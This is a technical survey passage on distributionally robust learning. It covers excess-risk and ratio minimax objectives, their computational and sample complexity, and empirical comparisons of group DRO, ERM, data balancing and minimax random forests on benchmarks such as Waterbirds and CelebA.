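Suppose the signal has a second component with a variance known to be exactly 1. The difference estimator would keep its factor of 0.750 for the first component. The ratio estimator would change its factor from 0.726 to 0.736, and the largest ratio would fall from 1.20 to 1.11. The second component adds 0.5 to both the error and the best attainable error, so excess error in the first component raises the ratio less. The ratio solution for one part of a problem can therefore depend on parts that have no uncertainty.

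Eldar and Merhav also write the problem as a semidefinite programme, which minimises a linear function subject to the condition that certain matrices have no negative eigenvalues. The original constraint must hold for infinitely many variances between l_i and u_i, but a standard result on pairs of quadratic functions turns it into a condition on one three-by-three matrix per component. Standard software finds the global optimum in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

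The search over γ also takes little computation, since each step needs only one formula per component. This depends on Eldar and Merhav's assumption, made for convenience, that a single change of coordinates separates both the signal and the measurement process into independent components. A general class of models has no such formula, so each value of γ requires a new round of training.

### When excess risk is too hard to compute

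The excess-risk game needs K more fits than the worst-case-risk game when the list is finite, and the extra computation can be far greater when the set is infinite. Kurtz and van Parys point out that minimising worst-case cost keeps a convex problem convex under standard conditions, but minimising the largest excess cost can become intractable even when the original problem is a linear programme, one of the easiest kinds of optimisation problem.

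In *On the complexity of minmax regret linear programming*, Averbakh and Lebedev (2005) studied linear programmes in which each cost can take any value in its own interval, independently of the others. They proved that finding the decision with the smallest worst-case excess cost is strongly NP-hard. This means that no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time, even when all the numbers involved are small, unless P = NP.

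A buyer choosing quantities of 50 items under uncertain prices illustrates the cause. To find the worst-case cost of an order, the buyer sets every price to its upper limit. The worst-case excess cost also depends on the rival order the buyer could have placed instead. The worst prices are high for items the buyer ordered more of than the rival order contains and low for items the buyer ordered less of, so the worst price list changes with the rival order. The excess cost is convex in the prices, so its maximum is at a corner of the set, with every price at one of its two limits. Fifty price intervals have 2⁵⁰ corners to check, or about 1.1 quadrillion, whereas a list of K distributions has K.

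If the buyer instead has a finite set of possible price lists, the problem stays easy. The buyer solves one linear programme per price list to find the lowest attainable cost, then one more to minimise the largest excess over those costs. A developer who wants to use excess risk therefore has a computational reason to describe the uncertainty as a finite set of scenarios, though the solution then offers no guarantee for scenarios other than those in the set and their mixtures.

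Sets of reweightings are an intermediate case. For all importance weights up to B, the worst-case risk has the simple formula from the previous section, but computing the largest excess risk also requires a search for the worst rival model. That search is generally not convex even when the loss is, because it maximises over rivals instead of minimising. GARO avoids much of this difficulty. It subtracts the lowest worst-case objective value for each set size, so the developer only needs to solve worst-case problems and search over one number, the set size. For general problems, Kurtz and van Parys offer an algorithm that starts with a few constraints and keeps adding violated ones.

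### Neural networks and the cost compared with ERM

The game's guarantee assumes that in every round the learner finds the best model for the current shares, or comes close. Standard methods can do this for linear models with a convex loss. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, and training can stop at a network far from the best one with no sign of this. If each fit falls short by up to e, the guarantee worsens by e, but the developer has no way to calculate e.

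The test for stopping early fails for the same reason, since its lower bound requires the lowest possible weighted excess risk. The reference networks used to estimate R*(P_k) also have an unknown error. Averaging the parameters of several networks doesn't average their predictions, so the developer can't merge a mixture into one network as with linear models. In practice, developers update one network and the shares together in small steps and keep the final network. The theorems for the two-player game don't cover this procedure.

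Agarwal and Zhang note that the minimax model also solves an ordinary weighted ERM problem for one particular set of shares. In the disease example, the difference threshold is the ordinary best threshold for a population in which about 29% of patients are sick. A developer who knew the right shares in advance could find the model with one weighted fit, so nearly all the computing goes into finding the shares. In a convex problem with only two distributions, the developer can search for the single unknown share directly. About ten fits locate it to within 0.1 percentage points, and two more estimate the best attainable risks.

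| Method | Training work | Models in memory |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | One fit | One |
| Game for worst-case risk | T weighted fits | T, or their average in a convex problem |
| Game for excess risk | K + T fits | T, or their average in a convex problem |
| Group DRO with small steps | One gradient per sample | One |
| Three-stage excess-risk method | One gradient per sample in stages 1 and 3, and one loss evaluation per sample in stage 2 | One at a time, plus K numbers |
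| Anytime excess-risk method | Two gradients and one extra loss evaluation per sample | K + 1, plus their running averages |

Among the small-step methods, group DRO calculates one gradient per sample, as ERM does, so it needs about as much computation as ERM for the same number of samples. The anytime method needs a little more than twice as much. Its memory use is a bigger obstacle for large networks, because with ten hospitals the developer would have to store and train eleven networks at once.

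## How much data the worst-case objectives need

Training minimizes the worst-case loss on a limited sample, which differs by chance from the distributions it was drawn from. More training rounds can't reduce the error this causes.

### The rate for one distribution

For a class of |H| models with losses between 0 and 1, every model's average loss on n records is probably within about √(log |H| / n) of its risk, so the excess risk of the ERM model is also of that order. Reducing the excess risk to ε takes on the order of log |H| / ε² records. For infinite classes of yes-or-no classifiers, the VC dimension d replaces log |H|, where d is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with 99 features and a constant term has d = 100, so reaching ε = 0.01 takes on the order of 100/0.01² = 1 million records.

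These rates leave out constant factors and often logarithmic ones. They are useful for comparing methods, but a hospital can't use them to work out how many records to collect.

### Reweighting records from one source

Suppose all n records come from one training distribution, and the uncertainty set is a finite list of reweightings with importance weights up to B. In their introduction, Agarwal and Zhang summarise their guarantee as

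largest excess risk of the trained model ≤ V + a term of order B/√n,

where V is again the lowest worst-case excess risk that any model can attain. Their Theorem 2 is sharper. Apart from factors for the complexity of the model class and the length of the list, its error term is

√(E[w²]/n) + B/n,

taken for the reweighting that makes it largest. The weights average 1 and never exceed B, so E[w²] is at most B. Once n exceeds B, the error is therefore at most of order √(B/n), as if the developer had n/B unweighted records.

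That agrees with a simple count. A limit of B = 10 covers any group that makes up a tenth of the patients, which would be 43 of the 430 Regensburg children. An error rate of 10% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points on 430 children and 4.6 points on 43. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) likewise shows that log |H| / (γε²) records are enough when the smallest group has a share γ of the population. Since B = 1/γ, the data requirement grows in proportion to B, whereas an error bound of B/√n would suggest that it grows in proportion to B².

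Milder shifts reduce the effective sample size much less. Matching the share of sick children in Düsseldorf took weights of 1.33 and 0.56, which give an E[w²] of 1.15, so the 430 reweighted records carry about as much information as 375 unweighted ones.

The proof starts with one model and one reweighting. The weighted loss has variance at most E[w²], so a standard inequality bounds the error of its sample average. Extending the bound to all models and reweightings at once adds the logarithmic factors. The same error term applies to worst-case risk, so at this level of generality neither criterion needs more data than the other.

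The guarantee has the same error term for every distribution, including those close to the training data. The variant that divides each distribution's excess risk by a measure of that distribution's weights does better when one model is best under all the distributions, because each distribution's error term then depends only on its own weights.

### Why excess risk varies less than risk

For squared loss and a convex class of models, Agarwal and Zhang's Theorem 4 reduces the error term to the order of

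√(V × B/n) + B/n.

If some model is nearly the best under every distribution, V is close to zero and the error shrinks like B/n instead of √(B/n).

Excess risk can take far fewer records to estimate than risk, because two models tested on the same record share most of their loss. Suppose the outcome is a fixed mean plus normal noise e with variance 1, and a model guesses 0.1 too high. Its loss is (e − 0.1)² and the best model's loss is e², so the e² terms cancel and the difference is 0.01 − 0.2e. The model's loss has a standard deviation of 1.43, and the difference has one of 0.2. Estimating the risk (the mean loss) with a standard error of 0.01 therefore takes about 20,400 records, while estimating the excess risk (the mean difference) equally precisely takes about 400.

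The difference also becomes less noisy as the model improves. If a guess is off by δ, its excess risk is δ² and the difference has a standard deviation of 2δ. The standard error therefore falls to the size of the excess risk after 4/δ² records, or 4 divided by the excess risk, which gives the 1/n rate. Agarwal and Zhang prove the general result behind this rate, that the mean squared distance between a model's predictions and the best model's is at most the model's excess risk. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) shows that the variance of the outcomes also cancels out of the average excess risk.

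Agarwal and Zhang's Proposition 6 gives an example in which worst-case risk converges no faster than 1/√n under the same assumptions. Each of two distributions has outcomes one unit above or below its mean, the two means are one unit apart, and the model is a single guess. The guess with the lowest worst-case risk is halfway between the means. Sampling error moves the guess by ξ, typically of order 1/√n. Moving toward one mean raises the risk under the other, so the worst-case risk increases by |ξ| + ξ².

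The two criteria do about equally well in this example, however. Minimising the largest excess risk on the sample puts the guess halfway between the two sample means. That guess is off by almost the same amount, and its worst case rises by the same formula. This is consistent with Theorem 4, because V is 0.25 here and the slower-shrinking term √(V × B/n) dominates.

A difference appears when V is zero. Suppose a model makes a separate guess for each of two groups, each with 10,000 records and normal noise of variance 1. The lowest risks achievable on the two samples will differ by chance, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.02. The group with the higher minimum determines the worst-case risk, so any guess that keeps the other group's risk below that level counts as equally good, including guesses with an excess risk of around 0.02. Minimising the largest excess risk instead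 selects the sample mean in both groups, with an excess risk of about 0.0001 in each.

### Sampling from every distribution

A developer who can collect new records from each of K hospitals isn't limited by the mix of hospitals in one data set. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, drew one record from every distribution (here, every hospital) in each round. For convex losses, the worst-case risk after T rounds exceeds the lowest achievable by an amount of order √(log K / T), which gives the total in the third row below.

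| Result | Records needed | With K = 10 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Lower bound for K distributions | K/ε² | 100,000 |
| Upper bound for K distributions | K log K / ε² | 230,000 |
| Early bound for group DRO | K² log K / ε² | 2.3 million |

Soma and colleagues proved the lower bound in 2022. Any of the K distributions might be the worst, so a developer needs enough records from each to tell an error rate of 30% from one of 31%, which takes on the order of 1/ε² records. The early bound is from Sagawa and colleagues in 2020, whose method drew one record per round and had very noisy gradients. For excess risk, the three-stage method of Lijun Zhang and colleagues needs the same order of records, K log K / ε².

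Some hospitals may be unable to supply a record in every round. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lets the number of records vary between rounds. If the number per round is fixed at any value from 1 to K, the total number of records needed is still of order K log K / ε². So with ten hospitals, drawing two records per round instead of ten takes about five times as many rounds.

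### Choosing where to sample

The table above holds the complexity of the model class fixed. *Multi-distribution learning* studies how many records a learner needs to come within ε of the lowest worst-case risk over K distributions. For a richer class, the important question is whether having K distributions multiplies the number of records needed or only adds to it. In the next table, d is 100, K is 10 and ε is 0.01.

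| Task | Records needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution | d/ε² | 1 million |
| K distributions, equal samples fixed in advance | dK/ε² | 10 million |
| K distributions, sampling as needed | (d + K)/ε² | 1.1 million |
| As above, but with one deterministic model from the class | at least dK/ε² | 10 million |

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) showed in *On-Demand Sampling* that the extra data requirement can be additive. For a finite class, their method needs (log |H| + K log K)/ε² records. It treats the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary, who need different data. The learner can compare every model on a single record from the current mixture, but can't reuse that record once the mixture changes. The adversary needs a record from each of the K distributions to compare them, but these records don't depend on the mixture, so later rounds can reuse them instead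 of drawing K fresh ones each time.

Lijun Zhang and colleagues found problems in how this analysis handles dependence between samples, but later work proved the rate in other ways. For classes with VC dimension d, the 2022 bound had an extra term of dK/ε, and a 2023 bound by Awasthi and colleagues had a d/ε⁴ term, which is 10 billion in the example. In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023), Zhang, Zhan and colleagues then proved that (d + K)/ε² samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently reached nearly the same rate, with an extra factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of K/ε.

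The saving requires a random mixture of models. Zihan Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, some problems need at least dK/ε² records if the answer must be a single model from the class. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao obtain a deterministic classifier with the smaller sample, but they guarantee only that its worst-case error is at most twice the best attainable, plus ε. If the best attainable is 10%, the limit is 20% plus ε.

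A construction by Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, shows where the saving comes from. Suppose there are 100 distributions and a perfect classifier exists. One distribution takes about 1,000 records to learn, ten take 100 each and the other 89 take 10 each, but nobody knows which is which. A developer who must fix the sample sizes in advance needs 1,000 records from each, or 100,000 in total. With three rounds of collection, the developer can:

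1. draw 10 records from every distribution, which is enough to learn and set aside the 89 easy ones;
2. draw 100 from each of the 11 that remain, which leaves only the hardest;
3. draw 1,000 from that one.

The total is 3,100. With only two rounds the developer has to skip a step, and the total rises to at least 11,000.

Each round of data collection takes time, and earlier methods that reached the best rate needed more rounds as ε shrank. Zihan Zhang and colleagues' method uses on the order of log K / ε² rounds, or about 23,000 for ten distributions and ε = 0.01. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao reduced this to √K rounds, up to logarithmic factors, without increasing the order of the total sample size.

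### Noisy labels and unknown best rates

When a perfect classifier exists, the rates improve to d/ε for one distribution and (d + K)/ε for K of them, or 10,000 and 11,000 records in the example. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, asked whether the faster rate survives when some labels are wrong at random. For one distribution it does, as long as the share of wrong labels stays well below one half. For K distributions with the same best classifier and a quarter of the labels wrong, any method needs at least on the order of

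d/ε + K × min(1/ε², d/ε)

records. In the example that comes to 110,000, no better than learning each distribution separately.

The extra data is needed to check the result. A learner that does well on every distribution must in effect be able to verify that it does, and distinguishing error rates that differ by ε, such as 25% and 26%, takes about 1/ε² records per distribution. The only alternative is to learn each distribution's best classifier and compare the learner's classifier with it directly, which takes d/ε records per distribution.

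These figures apply when the developer knows the label noise. If the best attainable error on each distribution is unknown, as it usually is when minimising excess risk, the lower bound gains a further term of K√d/ε, which adds 10,000 records here. To minimise worst-case risk instead, Hanashiro and colleagues need only the number of records given by the first two terms, up to logarithmic factors.

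### Groups of different sizes

Developers often can't choose the sample sizes. An early analysis by Mohri and colleagues gave every group an error bound that depended on the smallest group. Lijun Zhang and colleagues proposed two methods that give each group its own bound. The first draws from each group with a probability proportional to the group's size. The second draws from every group in every round, taking larger batches from larger groups. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

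| Records in the group | Learning from that group alone | Random draws | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.110 |

With random draws, the bound for the smallest group is 1, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. The batch method keeps each group's error close to the best its own records allow. Its error term is 1/n_min + 1/√n_i, where n_i is the size of the group and n_min is the size of the smallest group. The smallest group also limits the number of rounds, so here a group with far more than 10,000 records would gain little from the extra records.

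No allocation scheme makes up for missing records. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) studies how to choose treatments from past records. It finds that, if all groups are equally easy to model, the smallest groups dominate the error bound. It recommends collecting more records from those groups or, if that isn't possible, improving the models of their outcomes and treatment assignment.

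### Rare errors and f-divergence sets

Some f-divergence sets slow the convergence rate itself, because they allow very large weights on rare events. Suppose the set contains all reweightings w with E[wᵏ] ≤ 2 for some k above 1 (k = 2 gives a chi-squared ball). If a model errs on a small share p of patients, the worst reweighting raises its error rate to about p^(1 − 1/k).

Suppose p is one in 10,000 and the developer has 10,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the records contain no errors, in which case the estimated worst-case risk is zero. The true worst-case risk is about 1% for k = 2 and almost 5% for k = 1.5. With the weights capped at B = 10 instead, it would be 0.1%.

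The undetectable risk therefore shrinks like 1/√n for k = 2 but only like n^(−1/3) for k = 1.5. Reducing it to 1% takes about 10,000 records for k = 2 and a million for k = 1.5. Duchi and Namkoong studied this family of sets in 2021. Agarwal and Zhang describe Duchi and Namkoong's upper and lower bounds on the risk as sharp, but say the two did not examine excess risk.

### The price of a ratio

An error rate of p estimated from n records has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The developer needs this standard error to be small in absolute terms to estimate the difference, but small relative to p to estimate the ratio. Reducing it to a tenth of p requires 100(1 − p)/p records.

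| True error rate | Records for a standard error of 1 percentage point | Records for a standard error of a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,100 | about 230 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 99,900 |

The difference criterion needs the most data on hard distributions, and the ratio criterion needs the most on easy ones. With 99 records and a true error rate of 1%, there is also a 37% chance of seeing no errors, which would make the estimated ratio infinite or undefined.

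The ratio doesn't always converge more slowly, though. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (Chen and Ma, 2024) considers a newsvendor who knows only n days of past demand, and compares the excess cost itself with the excess cost as a fraction of the lowest attainable cost. This fraction is the risk ratio minus 1. Both measures shrink at the same rate, between 1/√n and 1/n, and a matching lower bound shows that no other ordering rule achieves a faster rate.

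How fast the excess cost shrinks with more data depends on how often demand falls near the best order. Let q be the cost of a missed sale divided by the sum of the costs of a missed sale and an unsold paper. The newsvendor should order enough to cover demand on a share q of days, and estimates that quantity from past sales. After n days, the share actually covered is within about 1/√n of q. If demand near the best order is reasonably common, the order itself is also within about 1/√n of the best one. The excess cost is at most the product of these two errors, or about 1/n. If demand almost never falls near the best order, the order can be far off and only the first error shrinks, so the bound on the excess cost is about 1/√n.

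The drawbacks of the ratio objective are its large constants and the assumptions behind its faster rates. To get those rates, Chen and Ma have to assume that demand is spread widely enough around the best order to keep the lowest attainable cost away from zero. Without any such assumption, getting within 10% of the optimal cost with 95% confidence takes at most about 3,250 days of data when q = 0.5. In the earlier example, where an unsold paper cost 0.10 and a missed sale 1.90, q is 0.95 and the same formula gives a bound of about 325,000 days.

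Chen and Ma note that a sharper bound exists, so the newsvendor may need less data than that. Earlier work showed, however, that the ratio becomes harder to guarantee as q approaches 0 or 1. Chen and Ma's bound for the difference gets worse only near 1, but it requires a limit on average demand. The ratio needs no such limit, because multiplying all demand by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged.

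## Training on known groups: gains and failures

The sample sizes in the previous section grow with the complexity of the model class, and for large neural networks they are too large to be a useful guide. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether minimax training helps these networks. Most such experiments study group DRO, and they usually measure worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

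### When a network fits every training example

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained image and language networks on three data sets in which a misleading clue often points to the right answer.

| Data set | Task | Misleading clue | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
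| CelebA | Tell blond from dark hair | The person's gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 sentences that follow despite a negation |

Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto water or forest backgrounds, which match the bird in 95% of training images. A network can classify most of these images correctly by recognising the background, but it will then fail on a gull in a forest.

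With ordinary settings, the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group, which left little training loss for group DRO to reduce. If the loss is zero on every example, the average loss and the loss in each group are also zero, so the network already minimises both ERM's objective and group DRO's. Using excess risk or the ratio doesn't help, because the best attainable risk estimated on the same examples is also zero, which makes the excess risk equal to the risk and the ratio 0/0.

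Group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, and on MultiNLI group DRO reached 66.4% and ERM 65.7%. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brought no improvement in this regime. Their Waterbirds results are an exception, with 76.9% for group DRO and 60.0% for ERM, perhaps because the two methods reach near-zero loss in different ways and produce different networks.

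They then kept the networks from fitting the data perfectly. For the image networks, they strengthened the penalty on the squared size of the weights by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA. In separate runs, they stopped training early, after one pass through the data for the image networks and three for the language network.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
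|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ordinary settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, ordinary settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

(A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.)

When a network can't fit all its training data, the objective determines where it loses accuracy. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.8 points below ERM's.

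The regularised ERM rows exaggerate the gain, because anyone concerned with the worst group would avoid settings that cut ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7%. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned the penalty and stopping time separately for each method. The gap remained wide: ERM reached 63.7% and group DRO 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 47.8% and 88.9% on CelebA, and 66.4% and 77.7% on MultiNLI.

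Even with the strong penalty, group DRO's training accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points above its test accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group (56 waterbirds on land) and 0.03 to the loss of the largest (3,498 images). Group DRO then treats the small group as worse than the large one until the small group's training loss is about 0.23 lower. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

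### Reweighting individual examples

Group DRO gives all examples in a group the same weight, while an f-divergence ball lets each example have its own. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for classification, allowing individual weights removes most of the intended protection.

Their first theorem extends the earlier point about weights up to B to every f-divergence ball. When losses are only 0 or 1 and the worst-case risk is below 1, DRO prefers the same model as ERM. Suppose two groups each make up half the patients. One model errs on 10% of each group, and a less even model errs on 5% of one group and 13% of the other, or 9% on average. With B = 2, the worst-case risks are 20% and 18%, so DRO over individual weights picks the uneven model, as ERM does. Group DRO compares the models' worst-group error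 rates, 10% and 13%, and picks the even model.

In practice developers can't minimise the error rate directly, so they train with a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss. Here the adversary's weight on an example depends only on the example's loss and rises with it. Multiplying each gradient by this weight has the same effect as ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises bad predictions even more. Hu and colleagues prove that any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss. The steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers, including mislabelled records, but still steers it towards the best classifier for the training distribution.

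To fix this, they let users define groups and reweighted only whole groups. They tested the method with linear models on eight data sets, grouping by class and allowing the class shares to vary within a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5. The table gives the results for three of the data sets, Adult (incomes), Letter (printed letters) and Satimage (satellite images).

| Data set | Average error: ERM | Individual weights | Group weights | Worst-case error: ERM | Individual weights | Group weights |
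|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

Group weights lowered the worst-case error on all eight data sets except Satimage. The tests used the same shifts the weights were trained for, so the results confirm that the method works as designed but don't show how it would do on other shifts.

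A recent experiment is consistent with the theory. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapted TabPFN, a network pretrained on tables of data, with a chi-squared ball and no groups. Plain averaging (ERM) had a mean worst-group accuracy of 47.3% on five data sets and 65.3% on six prediction tasks from American census surveys. Every setting that put more weight on high losses did worse, and the most extreme one had 37.1% and 60.1%. In earlier work with an ordinary network, chi-squared DRO was about 3 points ahead of ERM on the five data sets but 0.2 points behind on the survey tasks.

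### Stronger baselines

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) questioned whether methods like group DRO do better than ERM when ERM is trained with the same care. They compared nine methods on seven image data sets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. In each test they trained on all domains but one and measured accuracy on the remaining one. They tried 20 random choices of settings per method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

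| Rule for choosing the settings | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on validation data from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy on each training domain when left out of training | 63.8% | 61.8% |
| Accuracy on validation data from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four of the data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to larger networks, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning, and add that other methods might also improve with them.

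About 1.1 of the 1.5 points separating ERM from group DRO in the first row come from a single data set, DomainNet, where ERM scored 41.2% and group DRO 33.7%. On the other six data sets, the two are nearly level. The test also falls outside group DRO's guarantee, which covers only mixtures of the training domains. A set of cartoons, for example, is not a mixture of photographs and sketches. But developers often want a model that works in a new domain, and the study offers little evidence that group DRO will produce one.

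In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with reweighting, which draws each class or group equally often, and subsampling, which discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. They used the same three data sets on which group DRO had done well, plus CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. They tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times.

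| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 39 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 39 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 39 |

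(The percentages are worst-group test accuracies.)

A wider tuning search than that of Sagawa and colleagues removed most of group DRO's lead over ERM on the image data. The lead fell from 27.7 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41.1 to 7.2 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, it fell only from 11.3 to 10.4.

Subsampling keeps 56 images from each of the four Waterbirds groups, or 224 of 4,795 images (less than 5%), yet it had the highest worst-group accuracy. Its lead over group DRO is within the noise. Either the benchmark is too easy to distinguish the methods or, as Idrissi and colleagues also suggest, the reweighting methods make poor use of the other 95%.

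MultiNLI is the one data set where group DRO clearly beat the other methods that use group labels. Only about 7% of its training examples contain one of the negation words, so a network has to learn much more than that clue to do well. Subsampling would keep 6 × 1,521 = 9,126 examples, about 4%, and discard most of the data for learning the rest. Group DRO adjusts its weights to the losses during training, so it can correct for a mild clue without discarding so much data. This explanation is a conjecture by Idrissi and colleagues, and it fits an earlier result by Sagawa and colleagues, whose group reweighting did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI.

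### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons have continued to raise the baseline. *Contextures* (2025), a doctoral dissertation on representation learning theory, repeats the criticism that earlier gains from reweighting reflected poorly tuned ERM. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) replaced the ERM network in a standard benchmark of nine data sets with a stronger one. Worst-group accuracy rose on seven of the nine, in one case from 41.7% to 75.6%, and the average rose from 60.0% to 67.7% without any group labels in training.

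Developers may also be using the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) bases its setting on a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex than the other. Earlier researchers had balanced the training data by sex, which did not help. The model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which men and women had in different proportions, and the gap disappeared once the test data were balanced for these objects.

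Alloula and colleagues built four data sets on this pattern, in which a misleading clue agrees with the right answer for 95% of one subgroup and 80% of the other. In the test data it agrees only half the time. If the developer's groups are the two sexes, reweighting them can't bring the agreement below 80%, because it doesn't change the mix within each group. Reweighting groups defined by both clue and answer can bring it down to 50%. The researchers trained 306 models with group DRO, resampling and two other methods, using up to 15 ways of grouping the data. Some groupings did much better than ERM and others substantially worse. The researchers suggest that a grouping helps to the extent that reweighting its groups can reproduce the test distribution.

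Group DRO can tolerate some error in the groups if they still capture the clue. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, down from 86.7% when it trained on the correct groups. ERM with the same strong penalty reached 37.8%.

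Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested image models with very little data and extremely rare minority groups. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and a related method that retrains only the last layer on balanced data. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped develop, was the most consistent. It adds altered copies of training images in which the misleading clue no longer matches the label. The study applied group DRO to an already biased network instead of from the start, so it is weaker evidence about group DRO as developers normally use it.

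These results support group DRO in a fairly narrow range of cases. It improves performance on the worst group when the labelled groups capture the misleading clue and the developer has group labels for validation. In those cases, simple balancing often does about as well with less computation, although MultiNLI is the main exception. There is little evidence that group DRO helps in domains unlike any in training, or that reweighting individual examples can replace knowing the groups.

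### Random forests with a worst-case objective

The minimax objective is hard to judge with neural networks, because the results also depend on how training went. Freni and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using random forests. A regression tree divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome in each. Their recommended method grows an ordinary forest, keeps its divisions, and recalculates each tree's leaf values to minimise the squared error in the worst training environment. With the divisions fixed, this problem is convex, so standard software can find the global optimum.

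In the first simulation, both the inputs and the outcomes shifted between three environments. The researchers could calculate the curve with the lowest worst-case risk exactly. They measured each method's integrated squared error, which is the squared distance between its fitted curve and this optimal curve, added up over the inputs. Over 100 runs, the error averaged 2.25 for the minimax forest, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for group DRO with a neural network. Magging, which fits a separate forest to each environment and combines them, averaged 4.48.

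The 11.88 reflects the network more than group DRO's objective. In another test, Freni and colleagues gave all methods five identical environments, where minimising the worst case should not increase error. The minimax forest closely matched the ordinary forest, while neural group DRO still had the largest error.

A simpler simulation shows how the minimax forest reduces the largest error but raises the average error. Each environment has one slope for negative inputs and another for positive ones: (−0.5, 4), (3, 0.5) and (2.5, 1). Minimising the average error gives the mean of the three pairs, about (1.67, 1.83). The minimax solution is (1.25, 2.25), halfway between the first two pairs. The third environment has no influence on it because its error is never the largest.

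| Method | Largest squared error | Average squared error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 24.88 | 12.82 | 0.08 |
| Minimax forest, leaf values recalculated at the end | 16.75 | 13.65 | 1.03 |
| Minimax forest, all leaf values recalculated at every split | 16.54 | 13.75 | 38.56 |
| Exact minimax solution | 16.58 | 13.92 | – |

Recalculating the leaves at the end cut the largest error by a third but raised the average error by 6%. Recalculating them at every split took almost 40 times as long for very little extra benefit.

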